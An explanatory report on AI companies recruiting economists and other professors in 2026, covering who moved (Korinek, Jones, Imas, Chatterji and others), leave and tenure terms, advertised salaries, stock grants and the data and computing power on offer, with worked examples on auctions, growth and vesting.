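# AI companies' recruitment of economists and other professors in 2026

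## What was reported in July 2026, and what was new about it?

In the spring and summer of 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI models hired several well-known economics professors from American universities. The professors study how AI affects jobs and economic growth. Governments want answers to these questions, and the companies have a large stake in them. Technology companies had already employed economists for about two decades, but mostly to improve their own products and prices.

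In late July, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026) that AI companies had hired three economists since May. Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had gone to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia had gone to Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. All three had already published research on the economic benefits that very advanced AI might bring.

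Tiku opened with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who won the most prestigious award in his field and announced minutes later that he was joining the safety division of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Silicon Valley had recruited computer scientists and physicists for decades. According to Tiku, public anxiety about AI had now led the companies to recruit from philosophy, economics and public policy departments as well.

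Other outlets also covered professors' moves to AI companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported on computer scientists. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary of that report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, AI companies had hired several prominent professors from leading universities since January, including two who joined Meta in July. The summary also cited Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that departures had risen sharply during the year. The Atlantic wrote about professors in general. At the end of August, the Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes (2026) began by observing that economists tend to follow fashion, and asked whether they were falling into a trap of "money and data".

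Three economists is a small number, and these reports are journalists' lists of notable cases, not counts of everyone who moved. They show that the hires happened and that people inside universities noticed, but they don't show a general exodus of economists.

### Tenure, leave and stock

Professors at American research universities teach, supervise doctoral students and do research. They usually teach a few courses a year. They guide doctoral students through their first research, often for five or six years each, and then help them find jobs. Professors choose their own research topics, and their standing depends mostly on what they publish. A company that hires a professor full time does so for the research, and the professor's doctoral students have to find another supervisor.

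Tenure is a permanent post, and a university can dismiss a tenured professor only for grave cause. Professors typically earn it after a probation of six or seven years. The usual argument for tenure is that it lets scholars publish findings that powerful people dislike without much risk of losing their jobs. Company jobs rarely offer comparable protection, so a tenured professor who resigned to join an AI company would be giving up a permanent post for one that the company might cut in its next reorganization.

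A leave of absence removes most of that risk because the professor can work elsewhere for an agreed period, often up to two years, and keep the right to return. Tiku reported that Imas, Jones, Korinek and Tsimerman all took leave. The department has to cover the professor's courses and generally cannot fill the post permanently.

Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory often let established academics keep their university appointments at least part-time. These academics did research for the company while continuing to teach and train graduate students. Professors disagree about whether such double appointments have become rarer. Bari of New York University thinks they have, and blames the fierce competition for talent.

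A stock grant pays an employee in company shares or rights to shares, which the employee usually earns in steps over about four years. Suppose a company grants a professor $400,000 of stock, a quarter of it earned each year. If the professor returns to campus after a two-year leave, they give up half the shares. Those were worth $200,000 when granted, but would be worth $600,000 if the share price had tripled. A four-year grant therefore gives a professor on a two-year leave a financial reason not to return, and the reason is stronger the more the share price has risen.

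It's too early to know how many of the 2026 group of professors will come back to academia. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay in industry, according to Zhang. He thinks it would be very hard to give up industry's computing resources and return to graduate students who have little equipment.

### Economists in technology companies before the AI boom

Private companies have long employed economists for finance, litigation consulting and forecasting. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, it is largely a 21st-century development for technology firms to employ staff economists who do research and sometimes publish it. The bank lists eBay, Airbnb, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and Pandora among the employers.

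Several of these firms run markets. Airbnb matches travelers with people who have rooms, and eBay matches buyers with sellers. The companies have to decide which listing appears first, what fee to take and what happens when one side backs out. Economists had decades of theory about such rules. The companies had records of millions of transactions, and they could run larger experiments than any university could, showing one price or page layout to some customers and a different one to the rest.

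Peter Coles was an early example of an academic economist moving to a technology company. He spent eight years at Harvard Business School studying the design of efficient markets, some of that time working with Alvin Roth, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2012. Coles left for the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013 and was at Airbnb by the time the Taipei Times (2016) described technology companies luring economists with large data sets and salaries. Much of what that article said about Airbnb could have been reported about Anthropic in July 2026.

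The standard account of this period is *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (2019), by Susan Athey of Stanford and Michael Luca, then at Harvard. It found that hundreds of PhD economists had taken jobs in the technology sector over the previous five years, working on platform design, strategy, pricing and policy. In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Luca named professors, many of them tenured, who had left Harvard, Berkeley, Columbia, NYU and UCLA for technology companies. The article also suggested that technology companies may have been hiring more economists than policy schools were. Athey, who had worked at Microsoft, said in the article that companies often let top economists keep publishing in order to attract them.

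Amazon hired the most economists, far more than the three in the Post's story. CNN (2019) reported that it had hired more than 150 PhD economists within a few years, which probably made it the largest employer in the field after institutions such as the Federal Reserve. American universities produce only about 1,000 new economics PhDs a year. If Amazon spread its hiring over five years, it added about 30 economists a year, equal to 3 percent of the new supply.

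### What an auction economist does

Online advertising is an example of what these economists were hired to work on. Suppose a search engine has one advertising slot next to the results for "running shoes", and three shops want it. A click is worth $4 to shop A, $3 to shop B and $1 to shop C. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what a click is worth to them, A wins, pays $3 per click and gains $1 per click.

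None of the shops can do better by bidding anything else. If A lowers its bid to $3.50, it still pays $3, because its own bid doesn't set its price. If A bids below $3, it loses the slot and the $1 gain. If B raises its bid to $5, it wins but pays A's $4 for a click worth $3. Honest bidding is each shop's best policy whatever the others do, so the shops don't need to guess each other's bids. The search engine also learns what its slot is worth.

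The company gets paid per click, though, and people click on some advertisements more than others. Say that 2 percent of viewers click on A's advertisement and 4 percent on B's. An economist would rank the shops by bid times click rate, which is the expected payment per viewer if each shop paid its full bid:

- A: $4 × 0.02 = $0.08
- B: $3 × 0.04 = $0.12

B now wins, and C's bid is too low to matter if its click rate is similar. B pays the lowest bid that would have kept it ahead of A, which is $0.08 ÷ 0.04 = $2 per click. Over 1,000 viewers, B's advertisement gets 40 clicks and the company earns $80. Under the simpler rule, A would have won, and 20 clicks at $3 each would have earned the company $60.

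Real search pages have several slots, which makes intuition less reliable. In a simple example that ignores the different click rates, the top slot brings 100 clicks, the second brings 80, and each winner pays the next bid down. If everyone bids honestly, A takes the top slot, pays B's $3 per click and gains 100 × ($4 − $3) = $100. If A instead bids $2, it gets the second slot, pays C's $1 per click and gains 80 × ($4 − $1) = $240, so honest bidding is no longer the best policy. A company that extended the one-slot rule this way would get bids that no longer reveal what its slots are worth, and it would probably want someone on staff who could foresee this.

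### What changed in 2026

The auction economist can find out fairly quickly whether a new rule works, because the company can try it on part of its traffic and see whether revenue rises. The company also bears most of the cost of a wrong answer, so it has a strong incentive to get a correct one.

Neither holds for the questions the 2026 recruits work on. At Anthropic, for example, Korinek studies how to spread the economic benefits of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and he warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). No experiment on a slice of web traffic will settle whether that forecast is right. If it is wrong, much of the harm would fall on workers and governments that had planned around it. And while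 an AI company may sincerely want to know the truth about AI and jobs, it also has products to sell and regulation to worry about, so it has a stake in which answer the public hears.

The intended readers differ too. According to Tiku, the three professors will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. A Google spokesperson said that decision-makers needed more data to respond to what was actually happening. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, argued that quick publication helps policymakers act while they still can.

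Such research easily finds an audience. Molly Kinder, who used to work at the Brookings Institution and now runs an organization on AI and workers, told Tiku that lawmakers were reluctant to act without more data on jobs. On a Thursday in July, the Pew Research Center reported that 49 percent of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. The same day, Google released a study that found AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated that conclusion in headlines.

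The clearest novelty is that studying how the employer's own product affects everyone else has become a main job for senior economists at AI companies, when it used to be at most a sideline. Still, the line between old and new is not sharp. Athey and Luca's list of what technology economists did in 2019 already included policy, and some of those economists published. Before May 2026, OpenAI already had an economic research team and employed Chatterji, who was on leave from Duke University. The professors' reasons for going also look familiar, since data and pay drew Coles's generation too, although AI companies can also offer enormous computing power.

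The timing is partly explained by economists taking AI's threat to jobs more seriously. The title of *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, sums up this change fairly, though the article itself is more cautious. In it, Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that AI had not yet hit the labor market or radically changed corporate productivity, but that he thought it would. The article also described a survey in which most economists expected growth to pick up only a little. They considered rapid AI progress unlikely but plausible, and expected it to bring much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs if it happened. Economists had started to treat the companies' more dramatic forecasts as possibilities worth studying, though they largely hadn't accepted them, at a time when the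 companies held much of the data.

Two weeks before the Post's story, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it. Writing in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists lacked the information they needed about AI. He introduced Korinek, one of the organizers, as a professor at the University of Virginia, while Tiku listed him among Anthropic's hires by the end of the month. Both descriptions are accurate because Korinek was on leave from the university.

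## Who has moved, and on what terms?

Four economics professors hold prominent posts at AI companies: Anton Korinek and Chad Jones at Anthropic, Alex Imas at Google DeepMind and Ronnie Chatterji at OpenAI. All four are on leave from their universities. Among professors from other fields, several are also on leave, at least one has resigned, and the terms for some are unclear.

### Anton Korinek

Korinek went from outside adviser to employee in about a year. In June 2025 he joined a panel of ten economic thinkers who advise Anthropic on AI's effects on jobs and growth. In *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, Hendrick (2025) quoted him as saying he would guide research and comment on the company's assessments of its economic impact.

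On March 11, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had hired him for the Anthropic Institute, a new unit that studies how AI affects society. Anthropic said he would take leave from Virginia to lead a project on how AI could reshape "the very nature of economic activity". Tiku counted him among the hires since May, which is correct only if he started some weeks after the announcement.

Korinek still has a role at Virginia. In September, Cole listed him as co-director of the university's initiative on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. The initiative runs workshops where faculty and students plan for the effects of such AI on their fields.

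He spent his early career on financial crises and switched to AI in 2015. In a 2019 book chapter, he and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz asked whether AI could make everyone better off. They concluded that it could, but not through markets alone. Suppose AI raises a country's income by $100 billion a year while cutting wages by $30 billion. The owners of the AI and the machines then gain $130 billion. They could repay the workers in full and keep $100 billion, but they have no reason to unless the government taxes them. In practice, a tax might discourage some of the investment that produced the gain, and the owners might live in another country.

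His recent work is more about growth, including the forecast that fully automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. He doesn't think this has started. He told Cole that AI's effects don't yet show up in economy-wide statistics, and that spending on data centers would be hard to justify if AI stopped improving. That spending reflects investors' expectations, which are sometimes wrong.

### Chad Jones

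Jones, a professor at Stanford's business school, joined the Anthropic Institute on June 30, 2026. He is a leading scholar of growth theory, the study of why economies get richer over decades.

In Jones's account, lasting growth comes from new ideas, and ideas come from researchers. He and three coauthors found that ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Growth held up because countries kept adding researchers, which they can't do forever. AI that could do research would be a new source of researchers.

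Jones has also argued, with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, that the tasks AI can't do may hold growth back. Take a job that needs ten hours of work, and suppose AI learns to do nine of those hours instantly. A worker who used to finish one job in ten hours now finishes ten. Making the AI a thousand times faster adds nothing, because the remaining hour of human work sets the pace. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, output per worker rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*):

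- *s* = 50 percent: 2 times
- *s* = 90 percent: 10 times
- *s* = 99 percent: 100 times
- *s* = 100 percent: no limit from human work

The formula assumes that every task is essential, so nobody can skip the slow ones or replace them with more of the fast ones. If that is right, the last few percent of tasks matter a great deal, and Korinek's forecast depends heavily on AI research being fully automated. If people still had to do 5 percent of that research, the speed-up would be at most 20-fold. That would still be very large, so Jones's argument is a better reason to expect a limit on growth than to rule out a boom.

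Jones has also written about the dangers of AI. In his paper *The AI Dilemma*, he asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value fast, even spectacular growth justifies only a small risk. The acceptable risk is higher if AI also cures diseases, because the society is then weighing lives saved against lives at risk. Tiku correctly describes the three economists as having explored AI's potential benefits, but leaves out a good part of what Jones and Korinek wrote.

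Jones's leave probably has a time limit. Stanford gives tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). If Jones has not used any of that allowance recently, he would have to return or resign around mid-2028. Stanford allows longer leave for government jobs, an exception Condoleezza Rice used when she became Secretary of State. Jones also has a separate appointment to a Federal Reserve task force on AI.

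### Alex Imas

Imas announced his move on X on May 8, 2026, according to Blockchain News. He holds the new post of Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind advertised for someone to lead research on the economy after artificial general intelligence, including "the future of scarcity" and who would hold power and resources. The team also plans to study markets in which AI agents buy and sell for people.

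Imas holds a chair in behavioral science, economics and applied AI at Chicago, according to Chicago Booth's profile, *Alex Imas*. Behavioral economists study how people actually make decisions, including their mistakes. Imas has worked on risky choices, discrimination and how people delegate decisions to AI.

Imas makes his main argument about AI and jobs in an essay called *What Will Be Scarce?* As Buteau summarizes it, AI may make many goods cheap, and the scarce things would then be those whose value depends on a human taking part, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Imas calls this the relational sector. Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026) summarizes a Forbes article in which he said that the usual fear about AI and employment "gets the structural economics backward".

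For example, suppose a family spends $80 a month on goods and $20 on one piano lesson. AI then cuts the price of goods by three-quarters, so the same goods cost $20 and the family has $60 left over. The family spends $40 of that on two more lessons and $20 on more goods. The piano teacher's share of the budget has risen from 20 to 60 percent, even though the teacher is no more productive than before.

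The example works only if the family still has its $100, which it might not if a parent has lost a job to AI. The family also has to prefer a human teacher to an AI one that costs almost nothing. If many former office workers start giving piano lessons, the price of a lesson will fall. According to Buteau, Imas presents the idea as a way to think about a possible future, not as something he has measured.

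### Ronnie Chatterji and Andrew Hall

Chatterji moved well before the other three, becoming OpenAI's first chief economist in October 2024. He had researched entrepreneurship and innovation at Duke, and had served as chief economist of the Commerce Department and as White House coordinator for a law subsidizing American chip factories. The News International still described him as on leave from Duke in late September 2026.

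In an article about AI companies attracting faculty, The News International named Andrew Hall of Stanford alongside Jones as a business school professor who would be away this year, but it did not name Hall's new employer. Hall is a political economist who runs Free Systems, a laboratory that stress-tests AI models and tries out ways for people to keep a say in how AI is governed. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, he warned of "jobless prosperity", an economic boom with such heavy job losses that voters turn against AI.

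Andrew Hall's Stanford University profile lists him as an adviser to Meta and to a16z crypto, the research group of a venture capital firm. Professors often advise companies while working full time at a university, so these roles don't show where he is spending the year, and it would be premature to count him as an AI company's recruit.

### Professors in other fields

Most other recruits journalists have named are computer scientists, but companies have also hired from mathematics, physics and philosophy. The table lists the main cases. Zhang's summary of The Information's reporting covers Barkeshli and the recruits to Meta and Google DeepMind. Leiter (2026) reported the philosopher's move in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*.

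| Professor | Field and university | Company | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Mathematics, Toronto | OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | Leave |
| Jelani Nelson | Computer science, Berkeley | Anthropic | 2026 | Unclear |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Computer science, Stanford | Meta | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Computer science, Illinois | Meta | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Physics, probably Maryland | Anthropic | July 2026 | Unclear |
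| Rahul Jain | Computer science, Southern California | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | Leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosophy, Illinois | Anthropic | On leave by March 2026 | Left Illinois in fall 2026 |

Zhang places Barkeshli at the University of Virginia but probably meant the University of Maryland, where Barkeshli has been a physics professor for years. Zhang wrote that it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford or go on full leave. Jain's leave may be a sabbatical, since the Chinese term can mean either. Universities usually pay at least part of a professor's salary during a sabbatical, but Stanford pays nothing to a professor on leave at a company.

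Levinstein isn't the only philosopher involved. Anthropic has also hired one from the University of Texas at Austin.

### Who can still go back?

In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became Anthropic's first global affairs officer. He took leave from Stanford Law School, according to Social Science Space (2026). He also gave up the directorship of the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a Stanford institute that hosts visiting scholars, after only a short time in the job. The chair of the institute's board said the change surprised everyone there. His post at Anthropic, unlike the economists', isn't a research job.

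The people in the table, Cuéllar and the four economists make twelve in total. Seven are on leave: Jones, Korinek, Imas, Chatterji, Tsimerman, Jain and Cuéllar. Levinstein has resigned, and the terms for Nelson, Koyejo, Li and Barkeshli are unclear. Leave is the most common arrangement among those whose terms are public, and it would still outnumber resignation seven to five if all four unclear cases were resignations.

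Levinstein's case also shows that a leave of absence doesn't indicate whether a professor will return. He was an associate professor at Illinois who worked on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. He was already on leave at Anthropic when Leiter wrote in March that Levinstein would leave the university in the fall to continue at the company.

Douglas Finkbeiner did return to Harvard, where he is a professor of astronomy and physics. He spent the last academic year on leave working with Anthropic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). On October 1, the dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced that Finkbeiner would be its new senior adviser on generative AI. One return and one resignation are too few to estimate how often people go back, and most of those who moved in 2026 won't have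 to decide whether to return for another year or more.

Some professors work for an AI company while keeping their university job. Bari believes this has become rarer since ChatGPT's release, but Harvard started its Catalyst Professorships in 2024 to encourage faculty to keep up relationships with the private sector. Two of the first three holders work in AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is on the technical staff at OpenAI, and Michael Brenner, a physicist, does AI research for Google.

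### Trustees are not employees

Other academics have joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint a majority of the company's board. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on the risks of AI and its effects on society. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the economist and former Federal Reserve chair, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026.

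Trustees don't work for the company's managers, and they don't need to take leave from a university to serve. Stubbs is still an active member of Harvard's faculty. So neither he nor Bernanke is a professor whom Anthropic hired away, though the company gains from their reputations.

The two roles can still be close. Cuéllar was a trustee from January until August, when he stepped down to work for the company he had helped oversee. He has also sat on Harvard's top governing board, the Harvard Corporation, since 2019. Stubbs was the Faculty of Arts and Sciences' senior adviser on generative AI until a few weeks before he joined the trust, and in that job he helped get the faculty's members access to Anthropic's Claude. The Harvard Crimson reported that he would stay on the faculty's committee on generative AI. In a milder case, Korinek spent a year on the advisory panel, advising the company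 from outside, before going to work there.

### How many professors have moved?

The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who had gone to AI companies in 2026, and more than 80 current or former professors working at four of the companies. The second count includes people who moved long ago, so it can't show whether hiring has sped up.

The phrase "current or former" matters because a count of former professors can include people who left universities for industry years before their current employer hired them. Matt Botvinick, for example, joined the Anthropic Institute at the same time as Korinek, to lead its work on AI and the rule of law. He had been a professor at Princeton, but he had since been a senior director of research at Google DeepMind and was a fellow at Yale Law School. Hiring former professors like him does not take them away from teaching.

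The count of 22 is closer to what most people mean by professors leaving for AI companies. It is a minimum, because unannounced moves are easy to miss. About ten of the people described above moved in 2026, less than half of that number. They are also unusually prominent, and less famous professors may find it harder to negotiate two years of leave, so the share who resigned could well be higher among all 22 than among these ten.

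## What are they offered, and are the salaries a record?

Neither Anthropic nor Google has said what it pays Chad Jones, Anton Korinek or Alex Imas, and the main press reports of their moves give no figures. Tiku wrote only that leading AI companies offer "better pay and potentially also stock options in a trillion dollar company". So there is no public evidence that any of these economists received a record salary. The record sums in the news were offers to technical AI researchers, and a few of those offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

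Professors' average earnings are public, as are the salaries AI companies advertise for economists. Based on these figures, a senior professor at a rich university might get only a small raise in salary, and any large gain would have to come from stock.

### What economics professors earn

In 2025–26, full professors of economics at American universities that award PhDs earn $262,782 on average, according to the American Economic Association's *The Economics Profession*. Associate professors average $195,262, and assistant professors, most of whom don't have tenure yet, average $164,898. Economists at leading professional schools often earn more. Jones and Imas both teach at business schools, and Korinek has posts in Virginia's economics department and its Darden business school.

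*Appendixes to The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession* (2026) lists average salaries by university from a survey by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Full professors averaged $325,500 at Stanford, $292,000 at Chicago, $246,300 at Berkeley and $217,700 at Virginia. These averages include historians and philosophers, who usually earn less than economists, so a well-known economist at any of the four probably earns more than the average.

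The AAUP figures are also for about nine months' work, and many professors earn extra over the summer from research grants or teaching. Most universities in the survey convert full-year salaries to nine-month ones by multiplying them by about 0.818 (9 ÷ 11). Dividing by that number instead turns Stanford's $325,500 into about $398,000 for a full year, and the average for economics professors into about $321,000 if the economists' association also counts nine months.

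The University of Virginia is public, so anyone can request its payroll, as the student newspaper did for *Rosner, Beardsley and Ryan with top three 2026 University salaries* (The Cavalier Daily, 2026). Faculty members earned $144,240 on average, including many teachers outside the tenure system. Only 27 of the university's 25,600 employees earned more than $500,000. One was Michael Lenox, a professor at the Darden business school, who earned about $700,000, though some of that may be for administrative work. The article doesn't give Korinek's salary. Because a business school professor can earn so much more than the university's average, the average is a poor guide to what any one recruit gave up.

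### What AI companies advertise

Most employers in California have to state a salary range in job advertisements, but they don't have to say how much stock they offer. Anthropic advertises a salary of $300,000 to $405,000 for both its *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* and its *Research Economist, Economic Research*. The first post involves modeling growth and incomes in an economy with very powerful AI, while the second involves more work with data.

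OpenAI's job ad *Economist* offers $266,000 to $385,000 plus company stock to someone up to five years past the PhD. In 2025, OpenAI advertised a more senior post at $325,000 to $400,000, also with stock. The highest published figure is in *Head of Econ Lab*, a job ad from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The head of the lab will help choose which projects to fund.

| Post | Salary | Source |
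|---|---|---|
| Full professor of economics, average | $262,782 | American Economic Association |
| Full professor at Stanford, all fields, average | $325,500 for nine months | AAUP |
| Full professor at Virginia, all fields, average | $217,700 for nine months | AAUP |
| Research economist, Anthropic | $300,000–$405,000 | Anthropic |
| Economist up to five years past the PhD, OpenAI | $266,000–$385,000 plus stock | OpenAI |
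| Head of Econ Lab, OpenAI Foundation | $300,000–$600,000 | OpenAI Foundation |

The middle of Anthropic's range, $352,500, is only about 10 percent more than the $321,000 an average full professor of economics would earn over a full year, and less than the $398,000 for Stanford. Young economists gain more. An average assistant professor would earn about $202,000 over a full year, so OpenAI's range would mean a raise of 30 to 90 percent, before any stock.

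These advertisements aren't aimed at people like Jones, since Anthropic will consider an exceptional candidate who is still finishing a PhD. A famous professor can negotiate and may get far more than the top of the advertised range. The foundation's $600,000 is probably a better indication of the salary a senior economist can ask for, though Lenox earns more at Virginia.

Advertised pay has risen quickly. An Anthropic advertisement that was online by March 2025 offered economists $265,000 to $315,000. The top of the range has since risen 29 percent, although the newer posts may be more senior. Over roughly the same period, average faculty pay at American universities fell by about 0.4 percent after inflation, according to the AAUP.

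### The packages that did set records

The talk of record pay goes back to the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new AI laboratory and reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that they were real, according to Ning Mingliang (2026), a commentator for the Chinese site Huxiu. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

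Stone distinguishes a signing bonus, which is money for joining, from a package, which may include several years of salary and stock that the employee gets only by staying. A $100 million package spread over four years comes to $25 million a year.

Other reported offers were larger. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cited a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put Meta's largest packages at up to $300 million over four years.

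None of these offers went to an economist, and the reasons companies made them mostly don't apply to economists. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, explains the offers with a theory from the economist Sherwin Rosen. According to the theory, small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. A popular singer is the usual example, since fans don't want two lesser concerts in place of one good one.

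Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. A better training method can improve a product with nearly a billion users. Computing power is also scarce, so a company can run only so many large experiments. Suppose it can run ten, and a very good researcher learns something useful from two of them while a star learns from three. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much if both learn from the same two experiments. The star's third result may be worth a great deal of money to a company that thinks it is in a race.

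An economist's study of jobs doesn't improve the chatbot, and the company can usually get more economic research by hiring more economists. Technical researchers, unlike most economists, may also know the results of expensive experiments that a competitor hasn't run. Some of Meta's money also compensated researchers for stock they would lose by leaving other companies, and a tenured professor has no such stock.

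Famous economists might still command a superstar premium for their reputation. Lawmakers may read a paper by Jones that they would ignore if three unknown economists had written it, and a company facing new regulation could find that attention very valuable. No published figure shows that any economist has received such a premium.

Ordinary technical staff are a more useful comparison than Meta's stars. Epoch AI roughly estimates that most researchers at leading AI companies make around $1 million a year, while the stars make more than $30 million. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) reports that top industry scientists earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, but it also covers AI researchers. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), a computer science professor said that PhDs in company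 research jobs can earn up to five times what professors do, or up to $775,000 based on the professors' average of $155,000. If AI companies give economists anything like the stock they give these researchers, a senior economist could earn close to $1 million a year, but that is a guess.

### What stock could be worth after two years

Anthropic's stock became easier to value on November 19, 2026, when the company sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press reported an offer price of $83. According to Fortune, the shares fell below that price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4.

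Here is an invented example. Anthropic grants a professor $2 million of shares at $83 each, or about 24,100 shares, on the usual four-year schedule. After two years the professor goes back to the university and keeps half, about 12,050 shares. Before tax, these are worth:

- at $83 a share: $1 million
- at $120.35, which is 45 percent higher: $1.45 million

By returning, the professor gives up the other 12,050 shares. At the higher price, staying for two more years would earn another $1.45 million in stock, or about $725,000 a year on top of salary. That is more than the salary in any of the advertisements, so for someone with a grant like this, the share price could matter more than the pay negotiation.

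The grant's value depends heavily on when the company set the number of shares. Korinek and Jones joined Anthropic before it went public, so any grants they received on joining would have used an earlier price. If that price was $41.50, half the offer price, a $2 million grant would have included twice as many shares. The half that the professor keeps would then be worth $2 million at $83 and $2.9 million at $120.35. If the earlier price was above $83, the grant would have included fewer shares and be worth less. This may be true of grants made shortly before the sale, since Ning reported that some investors had lowered the valuation they were discussing from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

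Tiku mentioned stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the professor had 12,050 options to buy at $83, using them would gain nothing while the shares cost $83. At a share price of $120.35, the gain would be $37.35 per option, or about $450,000 in total. Because an option is worth less than a share, companies often grant more options than they would shares.

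The professor may also have to wait before selling. Companies that have just gone public usually stop employees from selling for several months, and the price can change a lot in that time. If Google gave Imas stock, he could sell it more easily because its parent company's shares have traded publicly for years, but he would still have to earn the shares first. OpenAI has put off its public offering until 2027, according to Ning, so for now Chatterji and his colleagues can sell only when the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares.

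In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, or roughly $11 million each on average, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Many had probably received their shares when OpenAI was worth far less. A professor who joins now gets shares at a much higher price, and so is less likely to make the same gains.

Signing bonuses can carry conditions too. Ning notes that top researchers often sign four-year contracts, and that employees who leave early must repay part of some large bonuses. A professor who plans to return could ask for a grant that pays out over two years, or for more salary and less stock. It isn't public whether any of the economists did so.

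### Data, computing power and influence

According to Tiku, companies also offer data, computing power and the chance to work on what they call the world's most urgent problem. Peter Coles's generation of economists got data too, but mostly on what people bought, rented or clicked on. Anthropic tells applicants they will work with usage data from millions of interactions with its AI, collected in a way that protects users' privacy.

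Outside economists can use only the data a company chooses to release. If Anthropic publishes only the share of conversations that are about accounting, for example, an outsider can't find out whether accountants started handing over whole tasks after a new model came out, but an employee may be able to check the same week.

Computing power lets economists run studies that a university budget might not cover. For example, testing an AI agent on 1,000 work tasks, with 20 attempts at each because the results vary, would cost $100,000 if each attempt cost $5. That is a large part of many research grants, and the economist may want to repeat the study when a new model comes out a few months later. An AI company can run the study on its own machines.

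AI companies also test their models before releasing them, so an economist on the staff may see what a model can do before outsiders can. Early access matters because economics papers can take years to appear in a journal, and a professor who studies the effects of today's model may publish when hardly anyone still uses it.

Colleagues are another attraction. At Virginia, Korinek joined a group of researchers from several fields who study human and machine intelligence, and he told Cole that the group had helped him keep up with AI. At Anthropic he works alongside people who build the models. They may tell him things they couldn't tell an outsider, although he may not be able to repeat them.

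The jobs also offer a chance to have influence. Anthropic wants its economists to publish forecasts of output, productivity and unemployment, and OpenAI wants work that informs decision-makers in government. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has promised never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill had claimed lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to industry. This is one person's secondhand impression, and Jones's place on the Federal Reserve's AI task force is evidence against it, because Anthropic said that he serves as an independent expert, and he would have been an obvious choice if he had stayed at Stanford.

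The jobs have drawbacks for people used to choosing their own topics. Anthropic advertises for economists who can work to tight deadlines and revise their findings in public as new data arrives. The company also says it concentrates on a few large research efforts and puts less value on "smaller and more specific puzzles", which may not suit professors who have spent their careers on them. On the other hand, the economists have no courses to teach and can spend the whole week on research.

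It is less clear which of these persuaded the economists. Tiku explains why such offers are hard to refuse but doesn't quote Jones, Korinek or Imas on why they accepted, and her quotes from Tsimerman, the mathematician, give no reason either. Journalists and colleagues have mostly inferred the usual explanations, better pay and better data, from the offers.

Cole's profile of Korinek, published after he joined Anthropic, explains why he switched to AI in 2015 but not why he made the move. In 2015 he was watching the technology improve quickly and had just become a father. He told his colleagues at Virginia about the switch before he joined them. AI companies weren't yet competing for economists who studied growth and jobs, so their money can't explain his interest in AI, though it may have influenced his move to Anthropic.

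## What do AI companies want economists for?

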